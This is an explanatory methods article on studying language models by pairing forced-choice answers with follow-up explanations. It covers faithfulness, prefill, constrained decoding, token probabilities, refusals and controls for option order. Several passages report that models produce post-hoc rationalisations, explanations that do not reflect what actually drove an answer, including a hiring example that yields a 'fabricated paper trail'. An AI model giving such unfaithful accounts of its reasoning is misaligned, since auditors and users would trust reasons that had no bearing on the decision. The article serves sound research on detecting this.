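# Forced-choice answers with follow-up explanations as a way to study how language models reason

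## What the method is and what it is meant to reveal

Language models are computer programs that produce text, and they underlie chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. To study how a model arrives at its answers, researchers often use a two-step procedure. They first ask a forced-choice question, which the model must answer with one of a few fixed options. Then, in the same conversation, they ask for a follow-up explanation of why it chose that option.

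Researchers can count the choices. Each explanation is an account of how the model arrived at its choice, and it may be right, incomplete or wrong.

### A choice between two flats

In an invented example, a researcher describes two flats to a model. Flat A is ten minutes from work and costs 1,200 euros a month, while flat B is forty minutes from work and costs 950. The researcher asks, "Which flat would you choose? Answer with A or B only." The model replies "A". In the next message the researcher asks, "Why did you choose that flat?", and the model answers that living closer to work saves an hour of travel a day, which is worth more than the lower rent.

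This is a sensible answer, and many people who had picked flat A would give it too. But because of the way a model writes, we can't tell from the conversation whether the hour of travel played any part in producing the letter.

A model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model processes all the text so far and assigns a probability, called a token probability, to every token that could come next. The software around the model selects either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the calculation on the longer text. In a chat, the researcher's messages and the model's replies form one text, with markers between the turns.

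Suppose that after the description of the flats the token "A" has a probability of 0.7 and "B" a probability of 0.3. If the software always takes the most probable token, the reply is A every time. If it samples according to these probabilities, about three runs in ten will give B, although the question is the same. Whichever letter is chosen becomes part of the conversation and influences everything the model writes next. In the runs with B, the model has to explain B, and it can easily do so by citing the saving of 250 euros a month. The letter alone also doesn't show how close the decision was. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of their own answers, argues that because the same model can give different answers and explanations for an identical input, nobody should treat a single run as definitive evidence that an explanation is accurate.

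### What each step contributes

Fixed options are useful because they make answers comparable. A researcher can show a model a hundred pairs of flats and report the share of answers that favour the nearer one, then raise the rent or switch to another model and report the share again. With free text, someone would first have to decide how to classify each answer. However, a model limited to A or B cannot reply that the choice depends on the tenant.

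If the model picks flat A in eighty cases out of a hundred, the researcher cannot tell from the count alone why. The pattern may come from a preference for short journeys, a habit of picking the option listed first, or a pull towards any description that mentions work. The researcher could vary such features one at a time, but the list of possible causes has no natural end. The follow-up explanation helps by providing a candidate. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of ways to explain language-processing models, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) count this among the main motives for explaining models, since scientists need hypotheses and asking for an explanation is sometimes the best way to get one.

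A choice and its explanation together make a testable claim. If an hour of travel really outweighs 250 euros, the model should still choose the nearer flat when the two descriptions swap places and that flat is labelled B. When both flats are ten minutes from work, it should no longer have a reason to choose the more expensive one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this into the principle that a good explanation should help an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. In the paper's example, a model gives different heart disease assessments for two patients whose profiles differ only in age. Age evidently made the difference, so an accurate explanation should mention it.

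Explanations vary in how much they predict about a model's later choices. "Location matters" predicts hardly anything about which flat the model will choose from the next pair, whereas "An hour a day is worth more than 250 euros a month" predicts enough that a researcher can check it against later choices and find it wrong.

### Faithful and merely convincing explanations

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. The usual reference is Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which describes a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction" and contrasts it with a plausible explanation, which people find convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other.

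In the example of the flats, readers could prefer a false explanation to a faithful one. If the model simply picks whichever flat comes first, the faithful explanation is that flat A came first. Readers would rate that explanation poorly because it is a poor reason for renting a flat. They would prefer the remark about the hour of travel, even though it would be false. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings should not be used to measure faithfulness, because anyone able to judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject comparison with correct answers, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer has to describe the mistake. They worry most about a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation, and takes the explanation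 for the model's actual reasoning.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the better-looking highlights and perform better at their task, although the highlighted tokens played no part in the system's decisions. The principle of Mayne and colleagues partly avoids this problem, since their observer has to predict the model's own answers, right or wrong. But they acknowledge that any plausible explanation, even one the model didn't write, might help an observer merely by supplying context.

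*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate to one another. If travel time and the order of the options both moved the model towards flat A, an explanation that mentions only travel time is not faithful by this standard. The paper allows that an incomplete explanation can still be informative. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that strictly faithful explanations exist, because any explanation simplifies what it explains and so must be wrong for some inputs. They would rather researchers ask how faithful explanations are for a given model and kind of question. This standard is more workable for follow-up explanations, which are seldom longer than a few sentences.

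*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions about the same explanation.

### Describing the process and causing the answer

In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) distinguished two easily confused properties of a model's stated reasons. The reasons have explanatory faithfulness if they describe the process that led to the answer, and causal faithfulness if the written reasons themselves caused the answer. The researchers noted that causal faithfulness requires, at a minimum, that the model write the explanation before the answer.

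A follow-up explanation cannot meet that requirement. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, set out the dependencies in two equations:

$$Y = f(X, U_Y)$$

$$Z = g(X, Y, U_Z)$$

X is the prompt, Y the decision and Z the explanation. The two U terms are everything else that affects the outcome, such as the model's general tendencies and chance in selecting tokens. In the example, X is the description of the flats, Y is the letter A and Z is the remark about travel time. The explanation depends on the letter, but Z does not appear in the equation for Y, so a researcher could delete the explanation or replace it with nonsense without changing the letter.

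The explanation may still be true. The same model processes the description of the flats again when it writes the explanation, so a stable tendency to weigh travel time heavily could shape both the letter and the reasons. But the model could also start from the letter and assemble reasons people commonly give for preferring short journeys. That would be a post-hoc rationalisation, a justification made up to fit an answer already fixed, and experiments have shown that models do produce them. Both processes can produce the same sentence about an hour a day.

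*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on evidence about models' self-explanations, distinguishes the computation that makes a decision from the computation that produces an explanation once the answer is fixed. The paper argues that a model could pass every behavioural test even if the computation behind its explanation never drew on the real cause of its answer.

A model can instead be asked to write its reasons before it answers. The text it writes while working towards an answer, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, can influence that answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* says that a reasoning trace is faithful only if the conclusion causally depends on the reasoning. If the same condition were applied to follow-up explanations, all of them would fail it, however accurate, because they come after the answer.

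Siegel and colleagues give reasons to separate whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer from whether it accurately describes what drove that answer. A capable model may not need its written reasoning to solve a task, so the text may have little effect on the answer even though it comes first. A model might also depend heavily on its written reasoning but use words in its own sense, so that the text causes the answer without telling a human reader what drove it. In an online summary of their work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues grant that, on existing evidence, explanations tend to be more faithful when they are causally important to the answer. They expect this to help less as models become more capable, because those models will do more of their reasoning inside a single calculation, before writing any of it down. If they are right, descriptive accuracy is worth measuring whether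 or not the text affected the answer, and follow-up explanations are a fair object of study.

### Where the procedure came from

The contrast between the two orders goes back to *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018). The paper used a large collection of sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Crowd workers wrote a sentence explaining each label. In one pair, an adult holds a stick in the first sentence and an adult is walking away empty-handed in the second. The explanation for the contradiction was that someone who holds a stick is using their hands.

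Camburu and colleagues then built two kinds of system. In PredictAndExplain, a classifier picked one of the three labels and a text generator wrote an explanation with that label as its first word. In ExplainThenPredict, one network wrote an explanation from the sentence pair, and a separate network chose the label from that explanation alone. Later authors call these approaches predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict. The plainer terms answer-first and reasons-first also describe whether the model commits to an option before or after writing its reasons.

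The original reasons-first design was stricter than current versions because it predicted the label from the written explanation alone. A present-day model that reasons before answering still has the question in its input, so it can answer without relying on the reasons it wrote. The strict design also depended on the explanations in its data usually giving away the label. Camburu and colleagues noted that this does not hold in general. "A woman is a person" correctly explains why a woman in the park implies a person in the park, and also why it contradicts the statement that no person is there. Because the same reason can support opposite answers, a follow-up explanation that seems to fit the chosen flat might have fit a different choice equally well.

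These early systems learned to explain from human examples. Six years later, Siegel and colleagues still put twenty worked examples with human-written explanations into each prompt, because their models had learned only to continue text. In *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) observe that instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests, can be asked for an explanation without being shown any examples. They suggest this could be an advantage because models may solve a task differently from people, and a model that imitates human explanations might then reveal little about its own method.

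With chat models, researchers could ask for the explanation in a separate request. *Mind the Gap* examines what models write "when prompted to explain their previous output". According to *Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?* (2025), developers ask for a chain of thought in the hope of a better answer, while an explanation written after the answer is meant only to explain. For Madsen and colleagues, as in much older work, a "post-hoc" explanation is one obtained after the model's training is complete, and it need not come after a particular answer.

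### Who uses it and what they hope to learn

Researchers who study moral judgement want to know both which option a model picks and what kind of moral reasoning it displays. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) examines models' decisions about whom to save and sorts the reasons they give by whether they appeal to outcomes or to duties. It compares models told to decide first with models told to reason first, since the order might affect both the decision and the kind of reason.

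Researchers who study preferences use forced choices to find out what a model favours and whether its preferences are consistent. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), the model is given two observations about the state of the world and must answer only A or B to show which implied state it would prefer. Researchers can also use the format to study risk, by offering a choice between a sure sum and a gamble and then asking the model for its reason. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a study of instilling values early in a model's training, includes a set of dilemmas about AI risk. In each one, the model must say which of two possible actions it would take.

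Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used both steps. They trained a model on constitutions, documents that set out how it should behave. The constitutions shared the same rules, including preferences for certain cheeses and for America, but justified them differently. One gave no justification, one said the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from American interests. The researchers had the model choose between cheeses, and between American and foreign companies, to measure whether it had acquired the preferences. They asked it why to check whether it had also acquired the justification. This is a favourable setting for the method because the researchers knew which reasons the training had supplied. Even so, a model may have learned to recite a justification that plays no part in its choices.

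Auditors have a more practical interest. Banks already have to audit their models, as Madsen and colleagues note, and European data-protection law has moved towards a right to an explanation of automated decisions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* argues that responsible use in sensitive fields requires auditing the reasoning as well as the outputs. In a hiring example from Mayne and colleagues, a model rejects an applicant and generates an explanation that gender and race played no part. An auditor can test this by changing the gender or race in the application and checking whether the decision stays the same. If the auditor files the explanation without this test, the result may be what Cheah and colleagues call a "fabricated paper trail", a record of reasons that had no bearing on the decision.

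## How to obtain the forced choice

Asking a model why it chose flat A assumes that it chose flat A. How far that is true depends on how the researcher got the answer. Researchers commonly tell the model to reply with one letter, write the beginning of its reply for it, block every token that would not form a permitted answer, or skip the reply and compare the token probabilities of the options. The same model can answer the same question differently under these four techniques, especially when it would otherwise have declined to answer.

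### Telling the model to reply with one letter

The example of the flats uses the instruction "Answer with A or B only", which requires only access to a chat. Asking this way measures what the model actually writes, which is also what an ordinary user would see. But the model may ignore the instruction and open with "Sure!", repeat the description of a flat without its letter, or decline to choose.

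The wording of the instruction affects which option a model chooses. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, put survey questions to six chat models under four instructions. The loosest was to select one of the options. Another added that the model should give only a single letter, and a third that it should start its answer with a single letter. The fourth included a sample question with the answer "C", which influenced the models' choices. With this sample, C was Llama2-70b-Chat's most probable letter about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent under the instruction to start with a letter. Changing the sample answer to "A/B/C" moved the choices towards A and B. Researchers who study preferences do better to describe the format in words and leave out the sample answer.

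The researcher then has to turn replies into data. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a program that searched each reply for an option identified the chosen one only 55 per cent of the time. A small language model did worse without examples (35 per cent) and better with four (72 per cent). After further training on 80 hand-labelled replies it reached 96 per cent, and after training on 1,000 it reached 99. One of the six models studied kept to the answer format so consistently that the researchers could match its replies to the options without a classifier.

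The label should record the option the model chose, even when that option is wrong. In an example from *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a model was asked for the least common multiple of 4 and 10. It answered 40 and named option C. The researchers labelled the reply C, although the correct answer was 20, option B.

### Writing the start of the reply

With a prefill, the researcher writes "My answer is" at the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Anthropic's *Messages*, the reference page for its programming interface, gives the example of a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun. The prefill is "The best answer is (" and the model continues with "B)". Hardly anything except a letter can follow the open bracket, whereas after "My answer is" the model could still write "that it depends on the tenant".

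A prefill measures which option the model names once its reply has begun as an answer, though the model might never have begun that way on its own. A prefill also changes the text the model conditions on, so the probabilities of A and B after "My answer is (" can differ from those at the start of an empty reply. Some models also detect that they did not write the prefilled words.

The researcher needs either an interface that accepts an unfinished reply or an open-weight model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters so that others can run it themselves.

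The prefill must stop before the option. Anthropic's former developer guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, included an example in which a user asks for the model's favourite colour and the prefilled reply ends "it would be green because". The developer has chosen the colour, and the model only supplies the reasons. Researchers can use this kind of prefill to study how models defend answers they did not give, but they can't learn from it which colour the model would have named.

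### Blocking every other answer

Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing anything except a permitted answer. The researcher lists the permitted outputs or describes them in a schema, a formal specification of the fields in a reply and the values each field can take. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and selects a token as usual.

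Commercial providers offer schemas under the name "structured outputs." A researcher can also use a tool, which is a function that a model can call by writing its arguments in a fixed format. The researcher defines a tool whose only argument must be A or B, then requires the model to call it.

Restricting the output to A or B produces a valid letter in nearly every run, but the researcher can't tell when the model would otherwise have written something else. A model that would have replied "I can't choose without knowing the tenant's budget" now returns A or B, which looks the same in the data as a clear preference. Adding a third permitted value, such as "cannot choose", lets the model give this kind of answer, but it also changes the question. Strict formats can also reduce accuracy.

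If the permitted answers are longer than one token, blocking can distort their relative probabilities. Suppose the permitted answers are "city flat" and "country flat". The model gives "city" a probability of 0.5 as the first word, but gives "flat" only 0.1 after it, because "centre" is far more likely. It gives "country" a probability of 0.3, and "flat" 0.9 after it. Without blocking, the model would write "city flat" with a probability of 0.05 and "country flat" with a probability of 0.27, which is more than five times as likely. With blocking, the software chooses the first word using only the 0.5 and the 0.3, so it picks "city" in five runs out of eight and then permits only "flat". Single-letter options avoid this problem.

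### Comparing the token probabilities

If the researcher can see the probabilities for the first token of the reply, one forward pass shows which option the model gives a higher probability and by how much. This requires an open-weight model or an interface that returns token probabilities.

Suppose that "A" has a probability of 0.42, "B" has 0.28, and all other tokens together have 0.30. Researchers often rescale the two options so that they add up to one:

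$$\frac{0.42}{0.42+0.28}=0.60 \qquad \frac{0.28}{0.42+0.28}=0.40$$

Constrained decoding would also produce this split of 60 per cent to 40 per cent over many sampled runs. The split does not show that nearly a third of the probability lay outside the options. A model that gave A 0.006, B 0.004 and everything else 0.99 would produce the same split, although it would hardly ever reply with a bare letter.

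The missing 0.30 could reverse the result. If every reply that starts with some other word went on to recommend flat B, 58 per cent of the written answers would recommend B and 42 per cent A. If all of those replies recommended A instead, its share would be 72 per cent. Researchers should therefore report the three original numbers along with the rescaled ones, and look at which tokens make up the remainder.

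Some of the remaining probability may belong to the options. Many models treat "A" and "A" with a space before it as different tokens, so their probabilities need to be added together. An option's probability can also be overestimated, because "A" can be the first word of a sentence such as "A shorter journey would be better, but the rent matters more."

When an option has several words, the researcher can score it by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. Longer options then tend to score lower because they contain more tokens. Wang and colleagues did not test this variant but called for studies that compare it with what models write.

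Comparing probabilities also leaves the researcher without a reply to ask about. Before asking "Why did you choose that flat?", the researcher has to either let the model write an answer or insert the top-ranked letter as the model's earlier reply, which may not be what the model would have written.

### Why the first token can disagree with the written answer

Suppose the first token is "Sure" with probability 0.90, "A" with 0.06 and "B" with 0.04. Comparing only the letters again favours A by 60 per cent to 40. But nine in ten replies will begin with "Sure", and the model will recalculate the probability of each letter after "Sure! I would choose flat". The new probabilities may favour B because the preceding text is different.

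In their two 2024 papers, Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They compared the option with the most probable first token to the option in the written reply, and called the share of disagreements the mismatch rate. Their software always selected the most probable token, so the disagreements did not come from random sampling.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues asked 414 questions on public issues from Pew Research Center surveys, ten times each with the options in a different order. Among the Llama 2 chat models, the mismatch rate fell from 66.2 per cent for the smallest (7 billion parameters) to 13.3 per cent for the largest (70 billion). The researchers also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Its questions have correct answers, so it shows how much the method changes a model's score. The table gives their results for six models told to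 answer with a single letter, plus the result for Gemma-7b from *Look at the Text*.

| Model | Mismatch rate on MMLU | Correct by written answer | Correct by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7b | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7b v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 70b | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7b v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 13b | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7b | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
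| Gemma 7b | 56.8% | 50.8% | 30.2% |

Gemma's score differs by more than 20 points depending on where the researchers looked for its answer. Several researchers wrote both papers, and the mismatch rates are identical for the three models that appear in both, so the second paper does not independently confirm the first.

Some of the disagreement comes from how models format their answers. In the later paper, Wang and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 models always began with a space and that Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so they also read the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. This made the results slightly more stable when they altered the questions, but still less stable than the written answers.

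Refusals explain another part of the mismatch. Llama2-7b-Chat refused 51.4 per cent of the time on the survey questions, while the 70-billion-parameter version refused less than 10 per cent. The smaller model also refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios. Comparing first tokens still gives a letter for each of those questions, so a researcher who used only that method would record moral judgements the model had declined to make. Wang and colleagues also found many mismatches without a refusal, so filtering out refusals would not have solved the problem.

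These rates describe models from 2023 and early 2024 and can't be assumed to hold for current ones. Researchers with access to token probabilities can easily measure and report the mismatch rate for the model and instruction they are using by having the model write its answers to a sample of the questions and comparing those answers with the top-ranked letters.

### Recording refusals and hedges

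If a model answers the question about the flats a hundred times, giving 42 As, 28 Bs and 30 replies without a choice, the result is all three numbers. "60 per cent chose A" is true only of the 70 replies that contained a choice. Rerunning the question until a letter appears gives the same 60 per cent but erases the evidence that the model often did not choose.

Replies without a choice also differ. Wang and colleagues' classifier used separate labels for refusals, for "I do not know" and for claims that no option was correct. A study of preferences needs at least two more labels, one for hedges such as "A if you value time, B if you value money", and one for replies that broke off or that nobody could interpret. A hedge can be the most informative reply because it states what the choice depends on. The researcher should keep the full text of every reply so that someone else can check the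 labels.

Models usually refuse some kinds of questions more than others. If one model answers everything and another declines the questions about immigration, their overall results may differ partly because they answered different questions. The fairest comparison uses only the questions both models answered, with each model's refusal rate reported alongside it.

Some refusals come from separate safety software. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that its safety classifiers decline still returns the normal success code, and the refusal appears only in the field for the stop reason. A script that checks only for error codes would miss it. Developers can also opt to have another model retry declined requests. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, this setting passes certain declined requests to the older Claude Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration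 guide*. An experiment should leave the setting off, or at least record which model produced each answer, because some choices may otherwise come from a different model.

A prefill or constrained decoding removes most refusals from the data. To estimate how many answers were forced, researchers can ask the same questions with a plain instruction and count how often the model declines. A follow-up explanation is especially suspect when the model usually refuses the plain version, because the model is then explaining a choice it normally would not have made.

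### Sampled answers and top-ranked options

If A has a probability of 0.42 and the other probabilities are 0.28 and 0.30, A ranks highest but appears in only about 42 of 100 sampled runs. Researchers should state whether they report the top-ranked option or each option's share of the sampled answers.

The temperature setting controls how random the selection is. At a temperature of 1, the software samples according to the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the more probable answer: at 0.5, a split of 60 to 40 becomes about 69 to 31, and at 0 the software always selects it. Anthropic recommends temperatures near 0 for multiple-choice questions, but adds that even at 0 the results are not fully deterministic. Low temperatures make sense for scoring tests, but in a study of preferences they make a close decision look unanimous.

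Without token probabilities, a researcher has to estimate the split by asking the question again and again, each time in a new conversation. Ten runs are too few. If the true split is 60 to 40 in favour of A, about one experiment in six with ten usable answers will show B ahead, and one in five will show a tie. The number of usable answers n for a given margin of error m, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is approximately

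$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

where p is the true share of A. For p = 0.6, a margin of 10 percentage points takes 93 answers, a margin of 5 points takes 369, and a margin of 3 points takes 1,025. A researcher who only wants to show that the model favours A at all needs about 200 answers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If three replies in ten contain no choice, as in the example, 369 usable answers require about 530 runs.

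These figures apply to one question in one exact wording. A researcher who needs only the average across many questions can use fewer runs per question.

### What commercial interfaces allow in late 2026

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can use all four techniques. Providers of commercial models decide which techniques their customers can use, and Anthropic withdrew several options during 2026.

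Prefill was the first method to lose support. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Opus 4.6, launched on 5 February 2026, does not support it. Sonnet models have also lacked support since version 4.6. On these models, a request that ends with an unfinished reply now returns an error stating that "the conversation must end with a user message". Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 still accept a prefill, but Anthropic scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November 2026 and warns that prefills can fail on the new Haiku 5.5.

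The history of the Sonnet line shows how the other settings changed. The table follows the migration guide and the release notes.

| Model | Prefill | Forced tool use | Choice of temperature | Answer without thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | No | No | Yes, except at the two highest effort levels |

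Starting with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, developers can no longer require the model to call a particular tool, or any tool at all. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 have the same restriction. The remaining settings are "auto", which lets the model decide whether to call a tool, and "none". Anthropic suggests combining "auto" with strict tools, whose arguments must match the schema. The model can still reply in ordinary text, so this guarantees a valid letter only if it calls the tool. For a forced choice, structured outputs are a closer substitute for forced tool use.

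Developers cannot turn off the reasoning that precedes a reply on Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Anthropic states this for Fable 5.1. These models therefore produce a reasoning trace before they answer, even if the visible reply is a single letter. Sonnet 5.5 can still answer directly with the right setting.

In June 2026, Anthropic's API reference listed no parameter for requesting token probabilities. A researcher using its newest models has to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers to find out how close a decision was. The ban on prefills covers only the last message of a conversation, so a researcher can still insert "A" as a complete earlier reply in the model's name and then ask why.

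OpenAI's interface reference lists token probabilities among the additional data a response can include, but they aren't available for every model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the settings for token probabilities and temperature unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that level, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so token probabilities are unavailable for those two. The GPT-6 models also support structured outputs.

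Even where the documentation permits token probabilities, the API may not return them in a usable form. A comparison needs the probabilities of both letters, including the one the model did not write. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users found that some models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the selected token, but requests for several alternatives caused server errors. Another user's post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes empty lists of probabilities whenever a schema was in force. These are users' own tests of earlier models, and OpenAI may since have fixed the faults. A quick trial request, using the exact model and format of the planned study, will show whether both probabilities are available.

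## How to check that the choice does not depend on wording or option order

Suppose the model chooses flat A and cites the shorter journey. The researcher then lists the same flats in the opposite order in a new conversation, and the model chooses the other flat and cites the lower rent. The rents and journeys were the same both times, so neither explanation accounts for the change in answer. The only difference was the order of the flats, which the model didn't mention in either explanation.

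If a model's choice reverses when the wording or option order changes, its reason for that choice explains little, so researchers should check the choice before they read the reasons. *A Survey on Selection Bias in Large Language Models*, by He, Zheng and Han, uses the term selection bias for decisions that change systematically when someone reorders or renames the options, or edits the question in some other way that keeps it equivalent. Testing for this bias requires many runs of the forced-choice question but no follow-up explanations.

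### Swapping the options

Counterbalancing means running every version of an irrelevant feature equally often, so that its effect cancels out. If the choice is between two flats, half the runs list the nearer flat first and half list it second. Each run needs a new conversation.

Suppose the model chooses the nearer flat 80 per cent of the time when it comes first and 40 per cent when it comes second. Half the sum of these figures gives the preference, and half their difference gives the effect of position:

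$$\frac{80+40}{2}=60 \qquad \frac{80-40}{2}=20$$

Averaged over both orders, the preference for the nearer flat is 60 per cent, and position moves it 20 points either way. The first order alone would have shown a strong preference for the nearer flat, and the second alone a preference for the cheaper one. With 100 usable answers in each order, the average and the position effect each have a margin of error of about 6 points.

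The average across both orders can mislead unless the position effect is reported with it. A model that chooses the nearer flat 60 per cent of the time in each order has the same average as one that always chooses it when it is listed first and 20 per cent of the time when it is listed second. A model that always takes the first option averages 50 per cent, which looks like indifference between the flats, although its answers depend only on the order.

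Three options have six possible orders, but three rotations are enough to put each option once in every place.

### Separating the position from the label

When the nearer flat moves to second position, its label usually changes from A to B as well. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, define positional bias as favouring an option solely because of the order of the options. An ordinary swap can't isolate this bias, because a preference for the letter A would produce the same pattern. The researcher has to vary position and letter separately, which takes four versions of the question. These invented results are consistent with the 80 and 40 per cent above.

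| Place of the nearer flat | Its label | Share of runs choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | 80% |
| First | B | 70% |
| Second | A | 50% |
| Second | B | 40% |

The average is still 60 per cent. The model picks the nearer flat 75 per cent of the time on average when it is listed first and 45 per cent when it is listed second, so position shifts the result by 15 points either way. It picks the flat 65 per cent of the time when it is labelled A and 55 per cent when it is labelled B, so the letter shifts the result by 5 points either way. The ordinary swap combined these two effects into a single shift of 20 points.

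Some versions list B before A, which is unusual and might affect the answers. Neutral names such as "the Park Street flat" avoid this problem. A model may also prefer some street names to others, in which case the researcher should swap the names between the flats.

### Separating the parts of a yes or no

Counterbalancing a yes/no question means also asking its reverse. Suppose the model answers yes to "Would you rent the nearer flat?" in 70 per cent of runs, and yes to "Would you turn down the nearer flat?" in 50 per cent. In the other 50 per cent of runs of the second question, it answers no, which means it would rent the flat. Its balanced preference for renting is (70 + 50) / 2 = 60 per cent, and the 10-point difference between this and the original 70 per cent is its bias towards "yes".

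This calculation doesn't show what causes the pull. When a question ends "Answer yes or no", a model that answers "no" could be rejecting the proposal, favoring the word "no", or favoring the last option. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) designed questions to separate these three possibilities.

Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on twenty moral dilemmas, using 23 configurations with different reasoning settings, for a total of 1.35 million trials. The two questions in the basic pair differ only in the verb, with one asking "Do you APPROVE" of an action and the other "Do you OPPOSE" it. A model that treats the verbs as opposites should answer yes to one and no to the other. Changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" then separates the effect of the word from the effect of its position.

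Huang had the models answer with letters, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, to separate the effect of the answer word from the effect of the verdict. Huang used two versions each of the verb, the letter that meant yes and the printed order, making eight combinations. If a model tends to choose the letter that means yes in all eight, Huang attributes the tendency to the verdict itself.

The results are on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a word effect of −0.70, a strong bias towards the word "no". GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased in the simple approve/oppose comparison, at −0.08. The test with letters showed that it had a verdict effect of +0.42, the largest verdict effect in the study. Effects in the other direction had hidden this in the simple comparison, so a researcher who only reversed the question would have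 missed it.

The figure for Luna depends heavily on the two verbs. When Huang replaced the whole question, so that "yes" meant one action in the first version and the other in the second, the attachment shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13, and the uncertainty intervals included zero. One difficulty is that "approve" and "oppose" aren't perfect opposites. Someone who neither approves nor opposes an action can answer no to both questions without contradiction, and Huang acknowledges that forced yes/no answers can't fully distinguish this from bias. For the flats, "rent" and "turn down" are closer to opposites.

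More reasoning reduced some of these effects but not others. At the maximum reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6's position effect shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but the model still favoured a particular word. Luna's attachment to the verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22 as reasoning effort rose. The simple comparison stayed between −0.07 and −0.09, so it revealed neither the original bias nor the improvement.

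The biases appeared mainly in dilemmas where a model was close to undecided. A model that strongly prefers one flat will choose it in any order, so an easy question can't reveal a position effect. Huang illustrates this with two models that showed little overall bias. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, and its choices still hardly shifted, which is good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and Huang estimates, using a statistical model, that its small total bias comes from two large effects that offset each other. Researchers should therefore test order and wording on close decisions, such as two flats whose differences in rent and travel time roughly balance for the model being tested.

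Huang's twenty dilemmas are a small set, and they may have appeared in the models' training data. The effect sizes may be different for questions about flats, but the same three things can be confused with one another in any yes/no question.

### Averaging over question templates

A study can also average over several ways of asking. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. Their survey, MoralChoice, gave 28 models 1,367 moral scenarios with two possible actions each. One action was clearly better in 687 scenarios, and neither was in the other 680. The researchers presented each scenario in six forms, using three question templates with the actions in both orders.

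The researchers sampled each form ten times for the ambiguous scenarios and five times for the clear ones. They calculated the share of answers for an action within each form and then averaged the six shares with equal weight:

$$\hat{p}(a)=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{z=1}^{6}\hat{p}_z(a)$$

Here a is the action and z is the form of the question. The researchers chose the equal weights. Nobody knows how often real users phrase a question each way, and Scherrer and colleagues note that other weights can lead to different conclusions.

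A model can again average 50 per cent in two ways. It can be undecided in every form, or it can always pick the first action in three forms and always the second in the other three. To tell these apart, Scherrer and colleagues calculated how uncertain a model is within each form and how consistent it is across forms. Their consistency score is 1 minus the average divergence between the share in each form and the overall share. The undecided model scores 1, and the model that switches between forms scores 0. In the clear scenarios, some of OpenAI's smallest models at the time were confident within each form but changed their answers with the template and the option order.

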